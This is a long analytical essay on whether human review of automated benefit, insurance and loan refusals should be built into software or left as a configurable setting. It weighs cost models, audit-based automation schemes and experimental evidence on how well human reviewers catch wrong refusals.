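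A lender has a reason to look for those customers, since each is a lost profit. An insurer that refuses a valid claim keeps the money unless the customer appeals, sues or leaves. A benefits agency with a tight budget is in a similar position. The incentive argument is therefore stronger for benefits and insurance than for credit, although regulators, courts and voters also put pressure on insurers and agencies not to refuse valid claims.

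Deployers that cannot switch review off may still have an incentive to weaken it, and they can do so by putting pressure on reviewers. Mencap, a British learning disability charity, criticised a government target of upholding 80% of original benefit decisions at internal review, at a time when tribunals were overturning almost 60% of the fit-for-work decisions that reached them. The two groups of cases differ, since only persistent claimants get to a tribunal. Still, a target like that gives reviewers a reason to agree with the first decision, and a deployer could set one even if its software required human review.

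### Why a promise may not be enough

The commitment argument applies even to managers who believe in review. Suppose two factories close and Pruitt's agency has 40,000 claims waiting. If review is a configurable setting, the director could turn it off and clear every claim scored above 0.7 overnight. The shorter queue would appear in next week's figures, but the harm would fall on people who mostly don't complain. A manager who expects to face that choice might reasonably want to give up the option in advance.

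Governments do break or replace written rules under pressure. New York's regulations required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but it was conceded at oral argument in *Goldberg* that the state did not meet those limits. OMB needed only a new memo to replace the 2024 federal policy about a year after issuing it, and an administrator can change a flag with far less publicity.

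Supporters can also reply that a constraint still leaves room for emergencies. It blocks only automatic refusals, so the director could still raise the approval threshold and pay urgent claims without review. She could not shorten the queue by having the system refuse claims.

But secrecy may be the larger part of the problem. The 2025 memo lets agencies waive the minimum practices if they publish the waiver and their reasons. A claims system could likewise let the director turn off review but automatically notify the legislature and every affected claimant. It would take evidence to show whether publicity would stop her as well as a lock would, and how often directors in her position give in.

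### The hierarchy of controls, when the control is a person

Safety engineers generally prefer design to instructions. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five ways to protect workers from a hazard, from most to least effective. The counterparts in the last column are only an analogy.

| Level | In a workplace | In a claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Correct the wage records, so that a change of owner no longer looks like missing pay |
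| Substitution | Use plant-based ink, not solvent-based ink | Have the software ask for a document where it would have refused |
| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Remove the software's permission to record a refusal |
| Administrative controls | Train staff, rotate jobs | Instruct caseworkers to review refusals |
| Personal protective equipment | Issue respirators | Give claimants a right to appeal |

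The upper levels work better because they depend little on what people do. Respirators protect only workers who wear them correctly and consistently, much as appeals protect only claimants who file them. CDC says the best engineering controls are part of the original design and prevent users from modifying them, which is close to a definition of an architectural constraint. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, similarly tells employers in *Hazard Prevention and Control* to choose the most feasible, effective and permanent controls.

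AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, which American hospitals can use after an accident, ranks interlocks and forcing functions among the "stronger" actions and double checks among the "weaker" ones. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool* explains that double checks rank low because they rely on people remembering to do the task correctly. A review gate fits this ranking badly because it is a forcing function that makes someone perform a check. Pharmacy Times (2007) describes a close parallel, a till that will not ring up a prescription until a pharmacist has recorded a final verification. The till ensures that the pharmacist signs, but not that she notices a wrong dose.

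The share of wrong refusals that a gate stops equals the share that reach a reviewer multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of those that reviewers catch. If an agency's setting sends 80% of wrong refusals to reviewers, who catch 40% of them, the agency stops 32%. Building review into the system would send all of them to reviewers, but if the extra work lowered the catch rate to 30%, the agency would stop only 30%. Overload is a familiar risk in medicine too. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 54% of studies proposing fixes proposed checks, and that many of the fixes were low in the hierarchy or would add to workload.

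Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that the ranking suits such work. They classified 42 safety measures planned by teams in four British hospitals, and they argue that the ranking sorts measures by superficial features and ignores how well each fits its hazard. For example, software that held a prescription until a pharmacist checked it counted as an engineering control, while a pharmacist who checked medicines on the ward and talked colleagues through their errors counted as a weak administrative one, though the ward pharmacist may well prevent more mistakes. They did not measure which of the 42 worked, so their study is a reason to be cautious about the ranking but not evidence for reversing it.

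Building review into the system meets only some of the requirements for effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. Software permissions can provide the first and help with the second. To keep review from becoming nominal when volume is high, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having reviewers judge the case before they see the system's recommendation, and requiring a written reason whether they agree or disagree. Similarly, under OPM's *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, a US agency's decision has its own justification only after an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result.

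*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a system's safety infrastructure, which may itself need overseeing. On that view, building in a review requirement is worthwhile, but someone also has to measure what share of wrongful refusals the reviewers catch. The hierarchy would also rank correcting the wage records above reviewing the refusals they cause, which is another reason not to rely on review alone.

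### Harmful approvals and bad processes

An approval can hurt the person who gets it. A borrower may take on a loan she cannot repay, and a claimant may spend a payment that the agency later demands back. Supporters could require review of approvals as well, as Anthropic's policy does for loans, but they would give up the quick approvals that make their proposal affordable.

Approvals can also hurt other people when the budget is fixed, because a payment to the wrong household is in effect a refusal of another one. In a dissent that also covered *Goldberg*, members of the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) warned that procedural protection could become "an intolerable drain" on the funds meant for food and clothing. The problem is now more serious in humanitarian aid because official development assistance fell by 23.1% in 2025, according to Nowak.

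In some disputes, approving one claim means refusing another, as when two separated parents claim the same child benefit. The agency can't approve one automatically and hold only the refusal for human review, so it would have to send every such claim to a person or accept that software will sometimes decide against someone.

The objection that a constraint can preserve a bad process is harder to answer. The Blueprint itself mentions a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her history with her dog's. She tracked down the mistake, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, so the refusal stood even though there were people between the software and the patient.

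The alternative to software may also be worse. Nowak cites an aid programme in Togo that ranked households from mobile-phone data. It missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach, but the government's geographic methods would have missed 55% to 67%, and a better survey-based method needed a national registry that Togo did not have. A rule that made phone-based ranking impractical could have left more poor households without aid.

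Supporters can reply that the requirement need not be permanent. A supplier or legislature could require a published comparison of reviewed and unreviewed decisions after two years, and let deployers turn review off if the reviewers had made decisions worse. Choosing who judges the comparison would be difficult, because a deployer that wants to turn review off would have reason to find that its reviewers add nothing.

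## The case for leaving review to configuration

The argument for making review configurable begins with the fact that some reviews are worth far more than others. A caseworker who opens Joan Pruitt's file can find half her wages under another employer's number, but gains nothing by studying a second claim for a week that the agency has already paid. Supporters of configuration want the deployer to choose which refusals a person sees before they take effect, and to adjust that choice as its caseload, staff and software change.

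### Refusals that leave nothing to judge

Suppose a man of 40 applies for a pension that starts at 67, and a driver claims on a policy she bought the day after her crash. If the dates are right, the rules require refusal in both cases, and human review would only make the applicants wait longer for the same result. An instant refusal may even help the man if he mistyped his year of birth, because he can correct it while he still has the form open.

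The difficulty is telling whether a refusal rests on a plain fact or on missing information. In May 2026 Nebraska became the first state to apply new federal work rules to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The rules require adults they cover to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering unless they are exempt. According to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*, the state used government databases to confirm that 8 in 10 enrollees met the rules, so most people had nothing to send in. But in 92% of the cases where existing enrollees lost coverage, the reason was procedure or paperwork, without a finding that the person had failed the rules.

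Software can check whether a document arrived by the deadline as easily as it can check a date of birth, but a missing document is weak evidence that someone does not work. The argument from plain facts therefore holds only when a refusal rests on something the agency knows, rather than on something it has not received. A deployer could let software refuse the 40-year-old and still send every closure for missing documents to a caseworker.

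### Different laws, caseloads and staff

A supplier may sell one system to deployers that have little in common. Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements* (2026) explains that the Medicaid work rules come from a federal law, but states keep discretion over operations and verification. Their timelines also differ. States have until December 11 to decide whether to postpone benefit denials until July 2027, and Iowa has already declined the extra time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Some states still rely on decades-old computer systems.

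Staffing is just as uneven. KFF Health News' *States face another challenge with Medicaid work rules* reports that in December 2025 about 30% of applications in Washington, D.C., and Georgia took more than 45 days to process. An agency in that position would have to take staff time for extra reviews away from people still waiting for a first answer.

States had to change their procedures quickly in 2023, when a pandemic-era pause on ending Medicaid coverage expired and they had to process renewals for 94 million people with too few eligibility workers. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2025), in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, report that CMS, the federal agency in charge, offered new options that relied on automation, and that many states ended up with more efficient processes. This shows the value of flexibility, but not of automatic refusals, because a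 state that banned them could still have made two of the improvements the paper lists, verifying incomes from databases and reducing returned mail.

The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide* explicitly calls for local control. The guide, which health centres, insurers, software companies and others completed in 2026, warns that staff are unlikely to adopt tools that ignore state and county controls. It asks developers for "modular, configurable architectures" that agencies can adapt to their own rules without redesigning the whole system. It also suggests routing cases by the software's confidence that a person is eligible: streamlined approval at 95% or more, confirmation by a person from 80% to 94%, and a request for more information below 80%.

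None of those routes ends in an automatic refusal. The same guide tells agencies to prohibit fully automated denials and disenrollments, and to have a trained caseworker make the final decision before any adverse action. So the group wanted nearly everything to be adjustable except the point at which someone loses coverage. But it placed the ban under "procurement and governance", so a state could enforce it by contract and still own software capable of refusing people automatically. The guide records a consensus the group reached by voting, and the group did not test whether agencies that follow it make fewer mistakes.

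### A cost model

The simple test for prior review, e × k × H > c, leaves out delay and the new mistakes that reviewers make. With both included, reviewing a proposed refusal pays when

e × k × H > c + w + (1 − e) × f × L.

All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of proposed refusals that are wrong | 5% |
| k | Catch rate | To be found |
| H | Harm of a wrong refusal | $3,000 |
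| c | Cost of one review | $12 |
| w | Cost of the delay | $5 |
| f | Share of correct refusals that reviewers wrongly reverse | 2% |
| L | Loss from each wrong reversal | $1,000 |

The left side is $150 × k, and the right side is $12 + $5 + $19, or $36. So review pays for itself only if reviewers catch more than 36/150, or 24%, of the wrong refusals.

An agency with 2,000 proposed refusals a day would need 400 hours to review them at 12 minutes each, or 50 people working eight hours each. About 100 of the refusals would be wrong. At the break-even catch rate, reviewers would correct 24 of them and prevent $72,000 of harm. The reviews would cost $24,000 and the delay $10,000. Reviewers would also overturn 38 of the 1,900 correct refusals, which would cost $38,000, more than the reviewers' wages.

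Review would also raise the agency's wrong decisions for the day from 100, all of them refusals, to 114: 76 refusals and 38 payments. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the software. Here the software is right on about 95% of its refusals, and the reviewers are right on about 94.3% of the same cases. The reviewers break even only because a wrong refusal does three times as much damage as a wrong payment, so an auditor who only counted errors would recommend dismissing them.

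The result is sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1% of proposed refusals are wrong | None; even perfect detection costs more than it saves |
| 20% of proposed refusals are wrong | 5.5% |
| A wrong refusal does $10,000 of harm | 7.2% |
| A wrong refusal does $300 of harm | None |
| Delay costs $50 | 54% |
| Reviewers never reverse a correct refusal | 11% |

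In some programmes the error share may be far higher than 5%. Mondaq reports that CMS expects 15% of enrollees under the Medicaid work rules to lose coverage, including 6% who will lose it because of administrative or paperwork barriers. If half of that 6% qualified, a fifth of all terminations would be wrong, and even reviewers who catch few errors would be worth paying for. The catch rate has to come from experiments on reviewers.

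Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Let q be the chance that the software is right, r the chance that the result is still wrong after review, and H the loss from an error. Review is then worthwhile if

q < 1 − r − c/H.

Suppose a review costs $12 and leaves a 3% chance of error. Under the rule, a $3,000 decision should be reviewed if the software is less than 96.6% likely to be right, but a $50 decision only if that likelihood is below 73%. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for every kind of decision. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for settings, since any one rule that a supplier fixes for all its customers will be wrong for many of them. However, the rule treats all errors as equally costly, and Lonkar did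 not test it on real reviewers.

### Queues and attention

The $5 figure for delay assumes that the agency has enough staff. If it can staff only 300 of the 400 hours it needs each day, it falls behind by 500 cases a day, and after 20 working days 10,000 people are waiting. They include people whose claims a caseworker would approve, because the same staff handle the doubtful cases. Managers could hurry the reviews, but that would lower the catch rate.

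Supporters of configuration prefer to use the available review hours where they prevent the most harm. Yu and colleagues show that a deployer who can review only a fixed number of cases should rank them by expected saving and review the highest-ranked first. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before it. The proof assumes that one review does not affect the next, so it leaves out fatigue, which would further weaken the case for reviewing long lists of clear cases.

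SNAP, the US food assistance programme, shows how much the choice of cases might matter. Some states have an experienced worker check a decision before the benefits go out, but lack the staff to check every decision. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two aids for choosing what to check: a statistical score for each case's risk of error, and AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the pay slip. In the median state, bringing payment errors below a federal limit cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with both aids.

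The best arrangement also varied by state. In California, AI flags alone brought errors below the limit with little staff time. In Massachusetts they could not, because the AI could not detect enough of the errors. Some of the advantage in staff time comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and corrects a real error half the time.

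Supporters of built-in review can accept most of this. A system could require a person to decide every refusal and still use flags to show where to look, so that a duplicate claim takes 30 seconds and Pruitt's takes 20 minutes. The attention argument is a good reason to vary the depth of review, but it justifies skipping review only if even the 30 seconds are wasted, or if a run of easy cases makes reviewers careless with the next hard one.

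### Settings that have to be earned

A deployer that can turn review off at will may do so for bad reasons. One answer is to let the deployer automate a decision only after it has shown, with recent evidence, that the software makes few enough mistakes. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (August 2026), Deng worked out such a scheme for payment fraud.

As with Pruitt's claim, two thresholds on a score sort payments into those to approve, review or block. Staff investigate a random sample, including payments that the software would otherwise have handled alone. Once the true outcomes are known, the method calculates an upper bound on the error rate of each automatic action. It adds an allowance for change since the sample was taken, and permits the action only if the total stays within a preset limit. All other payments go to an analyst.

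Approving and blocking payments have separate error limits because their errors hurt different people. Deng allowed fraud to make up at most 2% of automatically approved payments in two datasets and 0.1% in the third. Legitimate payments could make up at most 5% of blocked payments.

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Reviewed by a person | Did the evidence justify automatic blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
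| Online purchases (IEEE-CIS) | 84.4% | 24.1% | No |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 67.4% | 46.0% | No |
| Cryptocurrency transfers (Elliptic++) | 81.3% | 43.1% | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because staff also audited some of the payments the software decided. On one day in the online-purchase data, the method had 6,643 audits with 85 errors, which gave an upper bound of 1.906%, just under the limit. The software approved 2,777 payments, left 490 to analysts and blocked none. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

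In two of the three datasets, the evidence supported a system that can approve or refer but not refuse, which is what an architectural constraint would have imposed from the start. The third dataset is the best evidence for leaving review to configuration. A permanent ban on automated refusals would have sent every transfer the software blocked to analysts for little benefit, because only about 0.5% of them were legitimate.

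A rule built into software also stays as strict as it was on the first day, even as the software improves. Deng's method adjusts to better software without anyone rewriting the limits. With a stronger scoring model instead of a simpler one, the share of payments the method allowed to go through automatically was 84.4% rather than 35.6%, 67.4% rather than 52.7%, and 81.3% rather than 36.4%.

Earning this kind of permission takes a lot of human work, and it is easily lost. In the online-purchase data, auditing 5% of payments left 27.0% of them for people to review. Auditing 10% reduced that to 23.2%, because better evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits themselves took so much time. The automation rates in the table hold only if error rates had not changed since the audits. When Deng allowed error rates to rise in each period by 2.5% of the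 limit, automation fell to 5.4% in the first two datasets and 59.5% in the third. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary, since past outcomes and current scores alone cannot guarantee today's error rate.

Lonkar calculates that a deployer needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a strict limit of 0.1%. In the invented cost model, review stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 1.2% of proposed refusals are wrong, whatever share of errors reviewers catch. The agency could show that its error rate is below that threshold by auditing about 250 refusals and finding no mistakes, which would take a small team a few days. But the cases must be independent, and one bad rule can produce a batch of identical errors that a small sample misses.

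What the limit applies to also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested software that gives a set of plausible answers and refers a case to a person when it cannot narrow them to one. The 15 datasets included several on credit and fraud. Such software can meet a target of including the correct answer in 90% of all cases, yet include it in fewer than 1% of rare ones, such as frauds. Setting a separate target for each outcome raised the figure for rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points. Wrong refusals are usually rare too, so an agency that monitors only overall accuracy could overlook nearly all of them.

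A deployer also needs a trigger that brings reviewers back when conditions change, but these triggers can send reviewers too few cases or too many. Deng ran a further test on synthetic applications for bank accounts, in which the largest allowance for change should have returned every case to review. The software still decided about 99% of them. Yu and colleagues had the opposite problem with software that warns when river water is too warm for salmon. When they tried their check for unfamiliar data at ten new river stations, it sent every case to a person.

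Deng used public data and simulated both the audits and the delay before outcomes became known. The study did not include real analysts' decisions or test for fairness. A benefits agency that copied the scheme would also have to measure how its reviewers handle cases, because the share of cases sent to them does not show this. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in business, evaluates the software and its human reviewers as one system.

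### Who ends up in the uncertain band

Many settings route cases by confidence, so that software decides those above a set threshold and people decide the rest. The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many cases the software handles and how accurately. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives an example about approving medical treatment in advance. A threshold of 0.4 lets software route 23% of cases with 64% accuracy, while a threshold of 0.95 lets it route only 0.9%, with 98.6% accuracy.

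Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, ask who the remaining people are. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 when a borrower's predicted chance of repaying is 50%, and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. A threshold of 0.8 would include everyone with a predicted chance between about 24% and 76%. The rule ignores race and sex, but lenders tend to have thinner and noisier records on groups they served badly in the past, so members of those groups are more likely to fall in that range. They then wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer gets the file.

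Sargeant and colleagues argue that under Britain's Equality Act this could be unlawful indirect discrimination, unless the lender can show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, although they say it is unclear whether the flags improve decisions. Their paper is a legal analysis that draws on earlier research, and they did not measure any lender's referrals.

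This objection also applies to built-in review. A system that can only approve or refer also instantly approves people it has good data on and makes the others wait. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model or setting different thresholds for different groups, and a deployer could do either whether review is built in or left as a setting.

Their paper also contains one of the better arguments against requiring human review. They cite research in which most human overrides either did no better than chance or favoured groups that already had an advantage. When the software has proposed a refusal, a biased reviewer can't make the applicant's result worse, but may correct mistakes for some groups and not others. Average catch rates would hide this, so a deployer would have to report them by group.

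### Who chooses the numbers

The deployer supplies most of the figures in the cost model but bears only some of the costs. Suppose an agency counts only its own cost from a wrong refusal, say $150 to handle an appeal. Even reviewers who caught every mistake would save it only $7.50 per case, while review would cost $36. The agency would correctly calculate that review loses it money, and would turn it off.

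The SNAP rules give states a similar incentive. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. Officials calculate that rate from a sample of households that receive benefits, so it includes overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials. A state that sought only to minimise its penalty would have its reviewers check approvals. Chohlas-Wood notes that the simulation does not show whether better-targeted checks would reduce wrongful denials.

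A deployer can also misuse referral. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses the software's uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve. A lender could discourage such customers by putting them in a slow queue, without formally refusing them.

Setting the limits in advance removes some of this freedom. Lonkar would have the deployer fix its error limits before seeing any test results and not relax them afterwards. If no threshold meets all the limits, the software may not decide alone. Deng likewise requires the organisation to choose its allowance for change before anyone looks at the audit errors. But both let the organisation choose its own limits, and it benefits from loose ones. A regulator could set the limits and the value of H, and let the deployer adjust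 everything else. Pruitt's agency could then raise its refusal threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 at any time, but would need new audits before lowering it again.

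## Whether reviewers correct wrong refusals

A review gate helps Joan Pruitt only if the caseworker who opens her file notices the missing wages and pays her. Supporters of both designs therefore need to know what share of wrong refusals reviewers catch. In the invented cost model, which assumes reviewers wrongly reverse only 2% of correct refusals, that share had to exceed 24%. If they reversed 10%, it would have to exceed 75%.

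Hardly anyone has measured either rate on real benefit, loan or insurance decisions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Researchers usually record how often people agree with the software, or how accurate the final answers are. Agreement alone is hard to interpret, since reviewers who agree with 97% of decisions may be careless or may have good software.

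### Judging before and after seeing the software's answer

The experiment that comes closest to measuring a catch rate used mock criminal cases. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system's assessment matched the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants gave their own verdict first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. The others saw the assessment before giving a verdict.

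In the third case, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But when the first group went on to confirm or change that assessment, only 43.2% chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment, and 58 corrected it. The other 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, rejecting the system's answer without reaching the right one. A caseworker might similarly doubt Pruitt's refusal but leave her claim pending.

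Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, clearer evidence and nine cases, three of which had a wrong assessment. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who saw it first. About 30% of each group corrected all three wrong assessments after seeing them. The average catch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 77%, because the 30% excludes people who corrected only one or two.

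The first experiment suggests a catch rate of roughly 34% to 43%, and the second is consistent with a higher one. Both figures would exceed the 24% threshold, but the participants were not professionals, and the system was wrong a third of the time. Reviewers who see one mistake in 20 files may be less alert.

People may also behave differently at work than in an experiment. The mock system imitated RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Many of the ratings that officials accept may be right, so these figures don't show how often they catch wrong ones. The figures are still a reason to doubt that people in a busy office question software as readily as paid volunteers do.

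### Correcting the wrong cases

Reviewers can also intervene often and make the results worse. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment from autumn 2021 in which Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university, to predict other people's scores on a maths test from short profiles. The students could choose advice from a statistical model or from other people, whose estimates the researchers had picked to be almost identical to the model's. When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points.

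So being able to adjust the model's predictions made people more willing to use it, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did, they tended to change it less. A claims reviewer with the same habits would miss the worst mistakes most often. But a student with a short profile had no way to check the model's estimate, while a caseworker can compare Pruitt's pay slips with the wage record.

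American judges have used risk scores for years, so there is more evidence on judges than on benefit caseworkers. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one study followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Adding information to a statistical model made it better at predicting those judges' decisions, but worse at predicting the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm. This suggests that the better judges used information that the others ignored or misused. If caseworkers differ as much, an agency could raise its catch rate by choosing reviewers carefully, and its average catch rate would be a poor guide to how well the person who gets Pruitt's file would do.

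### Reviewers with preferences of their own

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

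A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the two AI groups which AI they had, but the group with the fair AI was no more likely to follow it than the group with the generic one.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, led them to discriminate against women and Italians even after a warning.

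But the professionals often overrode the AI. When it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Their overrides neither prevented discrimination nor improved the results, which is a problem for regulators' tests of meaningful involvement that treat frequent overrides as a good sign.

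In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions. They saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An insurance reviewer with that attitude would be a poor check on refusals that save the insurer money.

The professionals in the experiment had little chance to show what a reviewer can add, because Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited the AI to information that the professionals also had. They could depart from its advice only by weighing the same facts differently, and their own prejudice influenced how they did so. They were also choosing between two applicants, which is a different task from deciding whether one refusal is wrong.

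Gaudeul and colleagues build on earlier work that includes two experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who distinguished automation bias from a narrower problem they call selective adherence. In selective adherence, people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, they followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. A reviewer with this bias would miss the most wrong refusals among people she already expected to fail.

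In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people with AI recommendations that favoured some races over others. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, yet people's choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. One remedy the researchers tried reduced the bias by 13%.

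### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The best-known critique of oversight rules, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, and the others stress human discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies also make matters worse by making bad software look respectable.

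Suppose officials think a system makes too many mistakes to decide cases alone. They could repair it or refuse to buy it, but a rule that allows the system as long as a person reviews each case also lets them use it anyway. If the reviewers cannot find the mistakes, the public gets the faulty system with an assurance that it is safe. Green recommends that software that needs many overrides be improved or no longer used.

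Reviewers are also easy to blame for a system's mistakes. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but places more of the responsibility on the people who chose a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time. In Pruitt's case, the agency could discipline the caseworker who signed her refusal without asking who designed a wage match that fails whenever a business changes owners.

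Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers would test this oversight first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers afterwards.

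Pruitt's agency could follow this plan by collecting old refusals that it knows to be right or wrong, having its caseworkers review them, and publishing how many wrong refusals they caught and how many correct ones they reversed. A supplier that builds review into its product would have to show that the review works, and a deployer that wants to skip review could use the same kind of test to show that its caseworkers add nothing.

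Some of Green's evidence is now dated, and sources disagree on what one of the main experiments found. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to predict what defendants would do before trial, with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the score did not make people more accurate. *Man and machine* says it did, but that people still performed much worse than the algorithm alone. Green's own article fits the second account, since it says advice can improve people's predictions but people are usually wrong about when to depart from it.

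People in these older experiments mostly saw a number or a short verdict. A caseworker today may get a draft refusal with reasons, written by a language model. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, so caseworkers given such drafts might catch fewer wrong refusals. But a written reason such as "declared wages do not match the employer's report" also gives a caseworker something specific to check.

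### Whether a weak check is better than none

Green also opposes letting algorithms decide alone. Reviewers who correct a third of the wrong refusals would spare many people an appeal, which is worthwhile even if another system would be better.

The most encouraging evidence comes from staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study of how they responded to erroneous scores, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. They were trained and doing their usual job, so the result is more relevant to a benefits office than an experiment with students would be. But they were deciding whether to look into a family, and staff who do that well may not be as good at spotting a wrong refusal.

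Even so, a weak check can leave applicants worse off if it makes the agency less careful about the software. Let k be the catch rate, e the share of proposed refusals that are wrong without a reviewer, and e′ the share that are wrong in the system the agency accepts because it has one. For the same number of proposed refusals, more wrong refusals get through with the reviewer if

e′(1 − k) > e.

With a catch rate of 30%, this happens once e′ is more than about 43% higher than e. For example, an agency that would have insisted on a 5% error rate might accept 8% because caseworkers check every refusal. After review, 5.6% of the proposed refusals would still go out wrongly. A limit on the software's own error rate that applies whether or not anyone reviews its refusals would prevent this.

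### The trap of adding a person

The experiments also help explain why people expect too much of reviewers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the mistake to lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up an early list for air traffic control, in which machines were better at repetitive work and people were better at improvising. A legislator who reads such a list may conclude that software should handle routine claims and that a person will take care of the unusual ones.

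This is a trap because the person and the software affect each other. If software pays all the easy claims, caseworkers see only the hard ones and may forget what an ordinary claim looks like. If the software is usually right, they get out of the habit of checking it. Crootof and colleagues say the combination is a new, hybrid system that can fail in ways neither part would alone.

Their examples come from settings where such failures kill people. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* hit another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, which seemed safer. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that the helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified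 version of the same system.

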